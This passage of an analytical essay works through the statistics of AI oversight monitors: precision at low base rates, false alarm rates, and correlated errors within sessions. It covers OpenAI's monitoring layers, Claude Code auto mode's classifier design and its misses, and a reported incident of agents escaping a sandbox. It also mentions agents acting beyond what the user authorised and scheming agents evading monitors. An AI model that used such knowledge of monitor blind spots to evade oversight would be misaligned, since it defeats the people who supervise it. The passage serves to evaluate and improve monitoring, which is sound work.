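The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every bad call. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the bound becomes 6/n. The rule also assumes that the calls are independent. Calls within a session tend to be alike, so 3,000 calls from 60 sessions provide less information than 3,000 calls from separate sessions.

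In the example, the monitor passed about 990,000 calls, and 20 of them were bad. An auditor who reads 3,000 of these calls will almost certainly find nothing. By the rule of three, up to 990 of the passed calls could still be bad. Since the monitor correctly flagged 80 calls, its TPR could be anywhere from about 7% to 100%. To show that the monitor catches at least half of the misbehaviour, an auditor would have to read about 37,000 passed calls and find none that are bad. When misbehaviour is rare, people can seldom read enough unflagged calls to check the TPR.

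One way to get more audits is to have another model do them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system with several layers. The bottom layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. The next layer is a language model that reviews what the agent did. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), OpenAI also sends this reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains that OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

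A random 5% sample makes the estimate simple. If the reviewer finds 4 real cases in the sample, the probes probably missed about 80 in total. If it finds none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 60 missed cases (3 divided by 0.05), regardless of the amount of traffic. The estimate covers only misbehaviour that the reviewer can recognise. OpenAI doesn't use the probes on its largest reinforcement learning runs or on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. All of that traffic goes straight to the reviewer, so there is no 5% sample, and a check on misses has to test the reviewer itself.

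### Base rates in benchmarks

StepShield's main test set has 7,935 runs, of which 639 are rogue, a base rate of 8.1%. Felicia and colleagues call this rate realistic, and even conservative, because ToolEmu reports a failure rate of 23.9% and AgentHarm reports rates of 62.5% to 82.2%. But both benchmarks are designed to find risky or harmful behaviour, so their rates are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

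The paper also gives a reason to doubt the 8.1%. The researchers used runs written by language models, based on patterns from 127 incidents, instead of real logs, partly because they considered genuine rogue events too rare for statistical evaluation. At 8.1%, such events wouldn't be rare, since a log of 10,000 sessions would contain about 810 of them.

StepShield's main language-model monitor uses GPT-4.1-mini. It has a TPR of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6%, so a flag multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 17. The precision that follows depends almost entirely on which base rate one picks:

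| Base rate | Where the rate comes from | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | The set on which the researchers measured the TPR and FPR | 94% |
| 8.1% | StepShield's main test set | 60% |
| 1.9% | Severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | The example at the start of this section | 1.7% |

Felicia and colleagues calculate the 60% themselves and present it as evidence that the monitor would be useful in practice. Elsewhere they overlook the base rate. They write that a version of the monitor using o4-mini, another OpenAI model, "is almost certainly correct" when it fires, with a precision of 99%. That figure holds when half the runs are rogue. This version has a TPR of 88% and an FPR of 0.9%, so its precision is about 90% at a base rate of 8.1% and about 9% at 1 in 1,000.

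The error rates are also uncertain. The researchers measured them on 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones, so the FPR of 5.6% comes from 6 false alarms, and the o4-mini version's FPR of 0.9% comes from one. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.6% figure runs from about 2.6% to 11.6%, so precision at a base rate of 8.1% could be anywhere from 42% to 76%.

The choice of harmless runs matters even more. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the GPT-4.1-mini monitor had an FPR of 36.4% and caught about 62% of rogue runs, which would make its precision 13% at the same 8.1% base rate. The researchers trust the smaller set more because it uses incident templates that played no part in developing the monitors. They argue that the clean runs in the larger set were unusually hard for the language model and unusually easy for the pattern-matching monitor, whose FPR fell from 77.8% on the smaller set to 18.6%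 on the larger one. This is a fair reason to prefer the smaller set for comparing monitors, but it doesn't show which set real traffic resembles. An operator who expects 60% of flags to be correct is assuming that it resembles the smaller one. In both sets, each clean run also performs the same task as a rogue run. Most harmless runs in the test set with the 8.1% base rate have no such counterpart, and may be easier for the monitor to classify.

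*PreAct-Bench* (2026) also uses a base rate of 8%. This benchmark shows a model the early steps of a plan, each defensible on its own, and tests whether it can predict if the plan will end in something unethical. The 8% is borrowed from elsewhere and is the approximate share of chatbot queries that are malicious. The researchers acknowledge that this is not the rate at which models misbehave, but call it the closest proxy. The rate of misbehaviour may be higher or lower, since an agent may refuse a malicious request or do something harmful that nobody asked for. StepShield and PreAct-Bench both arrive at about 8% by coincidence, so the agreement doesn't make the figure more credible.

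PreAct-Bench calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and at least 70% of its flags are correct. None of the seven models in the main comparison meets both conditions:

| Model | Miss rate | Precision at 8% | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 35% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B (instruct) | 27% | 89% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% | unknown |
| Qwen3-8B (instruct) | 32% | 45% | 0.9% |
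| Qwen3-8B (thinking) | 45% | 83% | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 52% | 88% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 90% | 9% |

The last column follows from the odds form. Six of the seven models miss too many unethical plans, so they would fail at any π. Only Gemma3-27B fails on precision alone, and it would pass if more than about 27% of plans were unethical. Doubts about the 8% base rate therefore do little to weaken the conclusion that no model passes. They matter more for the precision figures, because at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, at least nine in ten flags would be false for every model that raised any false flags.

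GPT-5.4 raised no false flags, so its measured precision is 100% at any base rate. But the benchmark has at most 1,000 ethical plans, so by the rule of three the model's FPR could still be as high as 0.3%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, its precision could then be as low as 19%. By subject area, GPT-5.4 meets both conditions for plans in academic life and narrowly falls short for law and contracts, where it misses 25.3% of the unethical plans.

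### What OpenAI's monitoring figures bound

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from a monitor in real use, which IT Brief UK summarises. Over five months, the monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did) from OpenAI's internal coding agents, covering the agents' private reasoning as well as their actions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those conversations were deliberate tests by OpenAI. No real conversation reached the highest severity, reserved for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

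These figures put an upper limit on the monitor's FPR. Tens of millions means at least 10 million, so if a conversation is roughly the same unit as a trajectory, at most about 1 trajectory in 10,000 set off a moderate alert. Even if all of those alerts were wrong, the FPR at that severity was no higher than about 1 in 10,000, provided that nearly all the trajectories were harmless. This is far below the FPRs measured in StepShield. The limit doesn't tell us the monitor's precision, and the deliberate tests make precision harder to interpret, because a correct alert on a test counts as a true positive even though the test isn't part of the natural base rate.

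The figures give an upper limit on the base rate only if the monitor's TPR is known. If the monitor catches 80% of moderate misbehaviour, at most about 1 trajectory in 8,000 contained any. If it catches 1%, the limit rises to about 1 in 100. OpenAI says it can't yet measure the miss rate with confidence on open-ended real traffic.

The same goes for the absence of alerts at the highest severity. With no alerts in n trajectories, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/n for the rate of misbehaviour that the monitor would catch, and 3/(n·TPR) for the rate of all such misbehaviour. For 10 million trajectories, the second limit is about 1 in 2.7 million if the TPR is 80%, and 1 in 33,000 if it is 1%. If the monitor can't detect a certain kind of scheming at all, the figures don't limit how often it could be happening. A scheming agent has a reason to avoid the monitor, so a TPR from cooperative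 tests is a poor guide to how much scheming the monitor would catch. OpenAI's monitor had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but the company says this test is easier than real deployment in several ways.

Employee reports provide some evidence of how much the monitor misses. It flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that nobody had. If the reported cases were a random sample of all misbehaviour, the share that the monitor caught would estimate its TPR. Catching all of 30 reported cases, for example, would put the miss rate below 10%. But employees report what they notice, and misbehaviour that is obvious to them is probably also easier for a monitor to catch, so this good evidence about conspicuous misbehaviour is only weak evidence about the rest.

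OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts, at most 1 in 10,000, is at least 190 times lower than the 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions with severe monitor evasion. The two rates are compatible because OpenAI's counts alerts that its monitor classified as worth a human's time, while SWE-chat's counts sessions that matched a detailed description of one behaviour. The agents, the users and probably the length of a typical record also differ. The share of false flags an operator expects would therefore depend heavily on which source they used for π.

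The monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, mostly in custom or local setups. That could still be thousands of trajectories, and misbehaviour may not be as rare in them as elsewhere. The March figures also excluded other kinds of work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI, the incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors. The base rate in those evaluations could not be estimated from the low alert rate among OpenAI's coding agents.

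## Monitors that approve or block tool calls

Action-level monitors judge a tool call before it runs, whereas OpenAI's monitor reviews what its coding agents have already done. The best documented action-level monitor is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic published error rates for it in March 2026. By November, auto mode was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

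### How auto mode decides

Suppose an agent in auto mode is fixing a bug. It searches the project for a function, edits a file, runs a script and then pushes the result to a shared server.

The search runs at once because tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, are on a fixed list of tools that skip the monitor. Users can also add rules that allow particular commands. Some users had written rules that allow any shell command or any Python script, and auto mode suspends these because otherwise the monitor would never check the commands that can do the most damage. Narrower rules stay in force, but Anthropic's documentation warns that they can still let through a destructive option that the user didn't foresee. It offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the monitor.

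The edit also runs without a check if the file is inside the project directory. Anthropic reasons that users can review such edits through version control.

The script and the push go to the monitor, as do web requests, changes to files outside the project and the delegation of work to a second agent. The monitor is a language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations, since a persuasive agent might talk the monitor into approving something. It also withholds the outputs of tools, where an attacker's planted instructions would appear. (A separate probe scans those outputs and warns the agent about suspicious ones, but it doesn't block anything.)

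The monitor works in two stages. The first gives a yes or no without reasoning, and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the second stage reasons through the same input and then decides whether to block the call.

Claude Code then returns the refusal to the agent, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way forward.

In the October 2026 version, a few blocks are absolute, such as the one on sending secrets outside the organisation. The others don't apply if the action falls under a listed exception or a message from the user describes that exact action. For example, a user who writes "force-push this branch" has authorised the agent to overwrite the branch's history on the server, but a user who writes "clean up the repo" has not.

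### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Exfiltration means sending data somewhere it shouldn't go.

| Test set | Number | Error measured | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
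| Real overeager actions | 52 | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic exfiltration attempts | 1,000 | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push.

With an FPR of 0.4% and a TPR of 83%, the likelihood ratio is about 208. Half of all blocks are therefore false when about 1 call in 209 is misbehaviour, a base rate of just under 0.5%. Anthropic didn't publish a base rate, so every row of the next table uses an assumed one.

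| Assumed base rate | Correct blocks per million calls | Misses | False blocks | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 99.8% |

If 1 in 10,000 tool calls is misbehaving, only about one in 49 of auto mode's blocks is correct. Out of a million calls, auto mode would still stop 83 of the 100 misbehaving ones and let 99.6% of the harmless ones run.

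The exfiltration set gives a higher TPR, 94.3%, but this barely changes the FDR. If 1 call in 10,000 were an exfiltration attempt and nothing else counted as misbehaviour, 97.7% of blocks would still be false positives.

### What each stage contributes

At the same assumed base rate of 1 in 10,000, a million calls pass through the two stages like this:

| | Misbehaving calls | Harmless calls | Odds of misbehaviour |
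|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 100 | 999,900 | 1 to 9,999 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 93 | 84,992 | 1 to 910 |
| Blocked after the second stage | 83 | 4,000 | 1 to 48 |

The first stage flags 93.4% of misbehaving calls and 8.5% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by about 11. The second stage judges only the calls flagged by the first. It blocks 89% of the misbehaving ones (83 out of 93.4) and 4.7% of the harmless ones (0.4 out of 8.5), so a block multiplies the odds by about another factor of 19. Together these give the factor of 208. The second stage discards about 81,000 false flags and about 10 correct ones.

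The 4.7% is a rate among harmless calls that the first stage has already flagged. Testing the second stage separately, on ordinary harmless calls, would probably give a much lower figure. If that figure were 0.5%, multiplying it by the first stage's 8.5% would give an overall FPR of about 0.04%, roughly a tenth of the 0.4% that Anthropic measured. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the predicted FDR would then be 84% instead of 98%.

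Multiplying the two stages' separate FPRs gives the combined FPR only if their false positives are independent. That is unlikely here, because both stages receive the same transcript and the same instructions, apart from the final one. If the first stage wrongly flags a push as a leak, the second often will too.

Separate error rates are also hard to combine when a monitor checks many rules and any one can stop a call. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested such a monitor for a company that sells one. The monitor used decision models, which answer a list of questions with probabilities instead of writing text. One model, Jev 1.14, had an FPR of 2.49% per rule, but with 23 rules it interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions (30.6%).

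If the rules had made independent errors at that rate, they would have interrupted about 44% of harmless actions. Several rules tend to misfire on the same action, which probably explains part of the gap. Another part arises because the 2.49% includes misfires on actions that were hazardous in some other way. The per-rule rate therefore can't replace a direct count of interrupted actions. Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule reduced interruptions to 12 of 252 (4.8%), and the share of hazards that the model detected rose from 89.3% to 98.2%.

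### How far to trust the inputs

Anthropic took the 52 overeager actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards. Misbehaviour that nobody noticed is missing from the set, and the monitor may be worse at catching it. Anthropic also tuned the monitor's first stage on these cases and used them to compare versions that did and didn't see the agent's explanations. Choosing a design partly for its score on a test set tends to inflate that score.

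The set is also small. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to 9 of the 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 30%. (The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases, since 3 misses would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs.)

This uncertainty greatly affects the number of misses but barely changes the FDR. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the FDR is about 98% at either end of the interval. Even if the true TPR were only 40%, the FDR would be 99%, but auto mode would miss 60 misbehaving calls per million instead of 17.

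The FPR of 0.4% corresponds to about 40 blocks in 10,000 calls. If the calls were independent, its confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 0.5%, which keeps the FDR between 97% and 99%. Anthropic describes the 10,000 as actual Claude Code tool calls and says that it evaluated the full pipeline, but it is not entirely clear whether they include all calls, even those that the allow rules pass, or only calls that reached the monitor.

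Suppose that nine calls in ten skip the monitor, that all misbehaviour reaches it, and that 1 call in 10,000 overall is misbehaviour. If the sample includes calls of every kind, the FDR is 98%, as in the table. If it includes only calls that reached the monitor, the base rate must also be calculated over those calls, which makes it 1 in 1,000 and the FDR 83%. A million calls of every kind would then produce about 400 false blocks instead of 4,000.

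Some of the 40 blocks may also have been correct. If 10 of the 10,000 calls were misbehaviour that nobody had noticed, auto mode would have blocked about 8 of them, and the true FPR would be closer to 0.3%.

Other users may see a different FPR from Anthropic's employees. By default, the monitor trusts only the working directory and the servers already linked to the current project, so it blocks a push to another repository in the same company until someone lists that destination as trusted. Anthropic says pushes to a user's own repositories are among the most common false positives. The March error rates also describe older default rules, which blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch. By October, the default rules allowed these pushes.

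### Newer and independent tests

In the study of paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that auto mode's miss rate on a separate set of synthetic attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, created the attacks and inserted them into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the monitor against some of them, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened monitor caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

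Anthropic didn't publish a new FPR with these results, so we can't tell from them whether a block has become more reliable. If the FPR stayed at 0.4%, raising the TPR from 88% to 93% would increase the likelihood ratio by about 6%. If the same changes also raised the FPR to 0.5%, the ratio would fall by about 15% overall.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the request left open which things to change or how much risk to take. The monitor judged 160 of the agent's actions. It missed 70.3% of the misbehaving ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. These rates imply 27 correct blocks and 22 false ones, so 55% of the blocks were correct, but about 57% of all the judged actions were misbehaviour. The likelihood ratio was 0.93, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, so a block was almost no evidence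 that an action was misbehaviour.

Ji and colleagues chose unusually ambiguous tasks, so, as they say, this doesn't refute Anthropic's figures. It does limit what one can infer from the ratio of 208, because most of the harmless calls behind it were probably easy to judge. Misbehaviour is more common after a vague request such as "clean up old branches", but the monitor may also be much worse at telling good calls from bad ones after such a request, so a block isn't necessarily more likely to be correct.

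In the same test, the allow rules let edits inside the project skip the monitor, and these made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. With those edits counted, auto mode missed 81% of misbehaving actions. The published rates imply that 51 of the 142 misbehaving actions were such edits, and a TPR measured only on calls that reach the monitor leaves them out. Agents often edited files when the command they expected to use was unavailable.

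A monitor can also lack the information it needs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired dangerous tasks with harmless twins that had the same request and command and differed only in the code the command would run. Auto mode, with an OpenAI model as its classifier, blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins. A monitor that is given only the request and the command cannot tell the twins apart, so its likelihood ratio should be about 1. One such monitor, TS-Guard, blocked 8.8% of each group.

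Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and then judges what the command did. It blocked 84.3% of the dangerous commands and 1% of the harmless twins, a ratio of about 85. The ratio is very uncertain because Caper blocked only one of the 102 harmless twins, but it exceeds 1 by much more than chance could explain.

### Comparable figures from other developers

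OpenAI has a similar monitor for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, which limits what it can change and blocks network access by default. When Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent reviews the request. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7.

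OpenAI reports that its reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and so denied 0.9%. If actions inside the sandbox count as approved, it approved 99.93% of all actions and denied 0.07%. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. If nearly all the real requests were harmless, the false positive rate is close to 0.9% and the likelihood ratio is about 100.

It would be a mistake to divide by 0.07% instead, which would give a ratio of about 1,300. The 90.3% covers only actions that the reviewer judged, but most of the actions used to calculate the 0.07% never reached the reviewer. The reviewer also cannot catch misbehaviour inside the sandbox.

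| Monitor | Test material | FPR | TPR | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, tested by Anthropic | Real calls; 52 real overeager actions | 0.4% | 83% | 208 |
| Auto-review, tested by Trębacz and colleagues | Real requests; synthetic overeager actions | about 0.9% | 90% | 100 |
| Jev 1.14 with examples, tested by Beno | Synthetic tool calls | 4.8% | about 99% | 21 |
| Auto mode, tested by Ji and colleagues | Ambiguous tasks | 31.9% | 29.7% | 0.9 |

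Auto mode is both first and last in the table, so the table does not rank the monitors. Differences in the harmless material probably explain much of the spread. The first two tests used ordinary work, while Beno included harmless actions designed to look hazardous. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, every row has an FDR of at least 98%.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's August announcement also includes a comparison based on Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety pipeline had flagged for review. The comparison does not measure auto mode's precision, though it is easy to mistake for such a measurement. A model graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database.

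Harmful actions of grade 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions where users approved commands by hand and in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

The 2.4% is closer to a measure of the precision of the separate pipeline that flagged these sessions, with a very strict definition of a correct flag. It isn't the share of auto mode's blocks that were correct. The pipeline flagged whole sessions, and a call that auto mode blocks never runs, so the harm in these sessions presumably came from calls that auto mode let through. A team could find the precision of auto mode's own blocks by reviewing Claude Code's list of recent denials, although Anthropic notes that the list leaves out calls that Claude Code blocked because the classifier gave no usable verdict.

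The comparison is some evidence that auto mode reduces serious harm, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the pipeline caught serious harm in 63 sessions of each. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares of flagged sessions with serious harm would still be 6.3% and 2.4%, with no difference in harm between the modes.

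## False alarms that share a cause

Auto mode's FPR of 0.4% is an average over 10,000 tool calls. It shows how many false alarms to expect, but not how they are distributed over sessions. Suppose a developer spends the afternoon working in a company repository that nobody has listed as trusted. The monitor may refuse every push for the same reason. A colleague who only works in a trusted repository may not see a refusal for weeks.

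A monitor that reads transcripts can also repeat its errors because its input changes little from one call to the next. When auto mode's monitor judges the eightieth call in a session, it reads nearly the same user messages and earlier calls as it did for the seventy-ninth. If it misread what the user allowed the first time, it will probably misread it again.

A monitor that judges N harmless calls, and wrongly flags each with probability FPR, raises N × FPR false alarms on average, even if its errors are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. In 1,000 sessions of 100 harmless calls each, an FPR of 0.4% gives 400 false alarms on average. FDR figures calculated from expected counts, such as auto mode's 83% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, also remain correct as long-run ratios. Correlation does change how the false alarms are distributed across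 sessions.

### Few sessions with many alarms

If the errors are independent, a session of 100 harmless calls has no false alarms with probability 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 67%. The other 33% of sessions have at least one, and usually only one. At the other extreme, a single cause makes the monitor flag either every call in a session or none. Only 0.4% of sessions then have false alarms, but each of those sessions has 100.

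The beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. It gives each session its own false alarm probability, p, which is close to zero for most sessions and high for a few. Within a session, the monitor flags each harmless call with probability p, independently of the others. False alarms are correlated within a session only because its calls share p.

In symbols, p follows a beta distribution, which is a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. The number of false alarms V in a session of m harmless calls is then binomial:

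p ~ Beta(a, b), with a = FPR·(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − FPR)·(1 − ρ)/ρ

V given p ~ Binomial(m, p)

With these values of a and b, the average of p is the FPR, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between the monitor's errors on two harmless calls from the same session. If the monitor wrongly flags one call, the probability that it also flags another given harmless call in that session is FPR + ρ(1 − FPR). For an FPR of 0.4%, even a ρ of 0.1 raises this probability to 10.4%, which is 26 times the FPR.

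The probability that a session has no false alarm is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ over all sessions. It equals the product of (b + i)/(a + b + i) for i from 0 to m − 1. With ρ at 0.1, a is 0.036, b is 8.964 and the product is 91%, so about 9% of sessions have a false alarm. The table compares different values of ρ, all with an average of 400 false alarms per 1,000 sessions:

| ρ | Sessions with a false alarm | Average number in those sessions | Standard deviation of the total over 1,000 sessions |
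|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1.2 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 24% | 1.6 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 4.6 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 19 | 142 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 100 | 200 |

Anthropic hasn't published a ρ for auto mode, so 0.1 is only an illustration. The model is also simplified, because it uses the same ρ for two calls an hour apart as for a call and its immediate retry.

When a single flag ends the run, as in Anthropic's stricter setup for test environments, false alarms do less harm if they bunch in the same runs. With an FPR of 0.4% and runs of 100 harmless calls, such a setup would end 33% of harmless runs if errors were independent, but only 9% if ρ were 0.1. In auto mode, a false refusal usually leads to one retry, so the total number of false alarms matters more than the number of sessions they fall in.

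Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, reports a similar effect in a method that checks whether a company hosting a language model has secretly replaced it with a cheaper one. The method can test several positions in the output of one session. If each test has an FPR of 1%, four independent tests would raise at least one false alarm in 3.94% of honest sessions. Liu estimated that scores from the same session have a correlation of 0.883, and in a simulation with that correlation the figure fell to 1.93%. The expected number of false alarms is the same in both cases, so each affected session has about two on average instead of one.

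The 0.883 is a correlation between scores, whereas ρ in the beta-binomial model is a correlation between flags, which is usually lower. In Liu's simulation, at least one of two tests raised a false alarm in 1.5% of sessions. The figure would have been 2% if their false alarms had never coincided, so both tests raised one in about 0.5% of sessions. This implies a correlation of about 0.5 between flags. With ρ at 0.5, the beta-binomial model gives a false alarm rate of 2.1% for four tests, close to the simulated figure.

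Statisticians sometimes treat this effect as a reason to loosen their thresholds. Das and Bhandari (2020), in *Observation on F.W.E.R. and F.D.R. for correlated normal*, simulated the Bonferroni procedure, which sets a strict threshold for each test to keep the chance of any false alarm below a chosen limit. When the test scores were positively correlated, that chance fell well below the limit. Das and Bhandari suggest adjusting for the correlation so that the tests detect more real effects.

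For a monitor, this adjustment could produce many more false alarms. Suppose an operator accepts at least one false alarm in 33% of harmless sessions. If errors are independent, that allows an FPR of 0.4%. With ρ at 0.1, the operator could loosen the threshold until the FPR reached about 1.7% and still have false alarms in the same share of sessions. But the average number of false alarms per 1,000 sessions would rise from 400 to more than 1,700.

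### Quiet weeks and bad weeks

The last column of the table shows how much the total varies around 400. Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, studied this spread in genetics, where researchers may test thousands of genes at once. Dependence between the tests greatly affects the variance of the number of false discoveries, and a formula that assumes independence is inadequate. Owen's formula takes account of the correlation between each pair of tests. If every pair of harmless calls in a session has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the number of false alarms in that session is

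m·FPR·(1 − FPR) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance for independent errors. The factor after it is called the design effect in survey statistics. For sessions of 100 calls with ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the standard deviation is about 3.3 times as large as with independent errors. A reviewer who expected between 360 and 440 false alarms per 1,000 sessions should instead expect between about 270 and 530.

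The share of flags that are false would vary much less than the workload. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, auto mode would also raise about 83 correct flags in these sessions, so the false discovery proportion would be 76% with 270 false alarms and 86% with 530. When most flags are already false, adding or removing some false alarms doesn't change the proportion much.

In a small trial, correlated errors can make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a team tests the monitor on ten sessions of 100 harmless calls and should expect four false alarms in total. The chance of seeing none is only 2% if errors are independent, but 40% if ρ is 0.1. Teams that saw none would conclude that the monitor hardly ever raises false alarms, while the others would see between six and seven on average. Although the trial has 1,000 calls, its result depends mostly on whether any of the ten sessions happens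 to produce many false alarms.

*Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* describes an extreme version of this pattern. The researchers analysed about 610,000 simulated and real datasets on DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA), with no real effects to find. Their statistical procedure limited how often a dataset had any false findings, but not how many it had. More than 95% of the datasets produced none, as the procedure guaranteed, but when the measurements within a dataset were correlated, the remaining datasets sometimes had false findings for as many as 20% of everything measured.

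Correlation can also distort estimates of the FDR. *The effect of correlation in false discovery rate estimation* (Schwartzman and Lin, 2011) models the number of false discoveries with a negative binomial distribution, which is closely related to the beta-binomial for rare events. It shows that correlation can substantially increase both the variance and the bias of the standard FDR estimator. Bias makes the estimate wrong on average, so combining many such estimates would not remove the error.

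### How much 10,000 test calls are worth

The design effect also shows how much information a test set contains. Dividing the number of calls by it gives the number of independent calls that would measure the FPR equally well. For 10,000 harmless calls with ρ at 0.1, the result depends on how many sessions they came from:

| Source of the 10,000 calls | Design effect | Equivalent independent calls |
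|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sessions, 1 call each | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 sessions, 10 calls each | 1.9 | 5,300 |
| 100 sessions, 100 calls each | 10.9 | 920 |
| 10 sessions, 1,000 calls each | 100.9 | 99 |

Even a very long session gives no more information about the FPR than 1/ρ independent calls, which is 10 here. A tester will therefore get a more precise estimate by collecting a few calls from each of many sessions than by collecting many calls from a few sessions.

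Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real calls but doesn't say how many sessions they came from. If they came from 100 sessions of 100 calls each and ρ were 0.1, the 95% confidence interval for the FPR would run from about 0.15% to 1.1%, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% if the calls were independent. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, auto mode's FDR could then be from 64% to 93%, instead of 78% to 86%. At 1 in 10,000, the wider interval matters less because the FDR would be about 95% or more throughout.

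Correlation also makes a very low FPR harder to verify. A tester can verify an FPR of 1 in 11,000 with 33,000 harmless calls only if the calls are independent. Under the beta-binomial model, with sessions of 100 calls and ρ at 0.1, the tester would need about 144,000. The increase is smaller than the design effect of 10.9 because the design effect describes the variance of the number of false alarms, not the chance of seeing none.

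A tester who knows which session each call came from can estimate ρ by looking at pairs of harmless calls from the same session. The monitor will wrongly flag both calls in some share of these pairs, and

ρ = (share of pairs with both flagged − FPR²) / (FPR·(1 − FPR))

With an FPR of 0.4% and ρ at 0.1, the monitor would flag both calls in about 4 of every 10,000 pairs. Even one session of 100 calls has 4,950 pairs, but nearly all the double flags will come from a few sessions with many false alarms, so the estimate will be rough unless the tester has many sessions.

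Some causes affect every session in a test, so comparing the sessions with each other can't reveal them. For example, Liu set an alarm threshold of 1.13 based on 64 honest measurements, then took 48 more with new random seeds. The median score rose from 0.67 to about 1, and the highest was 1.51, so at least one honest measurement would have set off an alarm at the original threshold. Liu raised the threshold to 1.51. The first 64 measurements could not have revealed the problem, because they all lacked whatever the new seeds introduced.

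Anthropic's test has a similar limit. All of its calls came from the company's own employees, so even thousands more of their sessions would not reveal a cause of false alarms that occurs only at other companies.

### When the agent tries again

Claude Code's auto mode stops after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic describes this rule as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. If the agent is running from a script, with no user present to take over, Claude Code ends the process.

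If errors were independent, the probability of three false refusals in a row would be 0.004³, or 6.4 in 100 million, so the rule would almost never stop an agent doing harmless work. But the agent often makes its next call because of the refusal, and that call may retry the same thing. The agent receives the refusal as a tool result, which the monitor does not read, so the monitor presumably judges the retry from almost the same transcript as before.

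Suppose the monitor refuses a harmless retry with probability s. The probability of three false refusals in a row is then 0.004 × s². If s is one half, this is 1 in 1,000, more than 15,000 times the figure for independent errors. The last column assumes a session in which the agent attempts 100 harmless actions:

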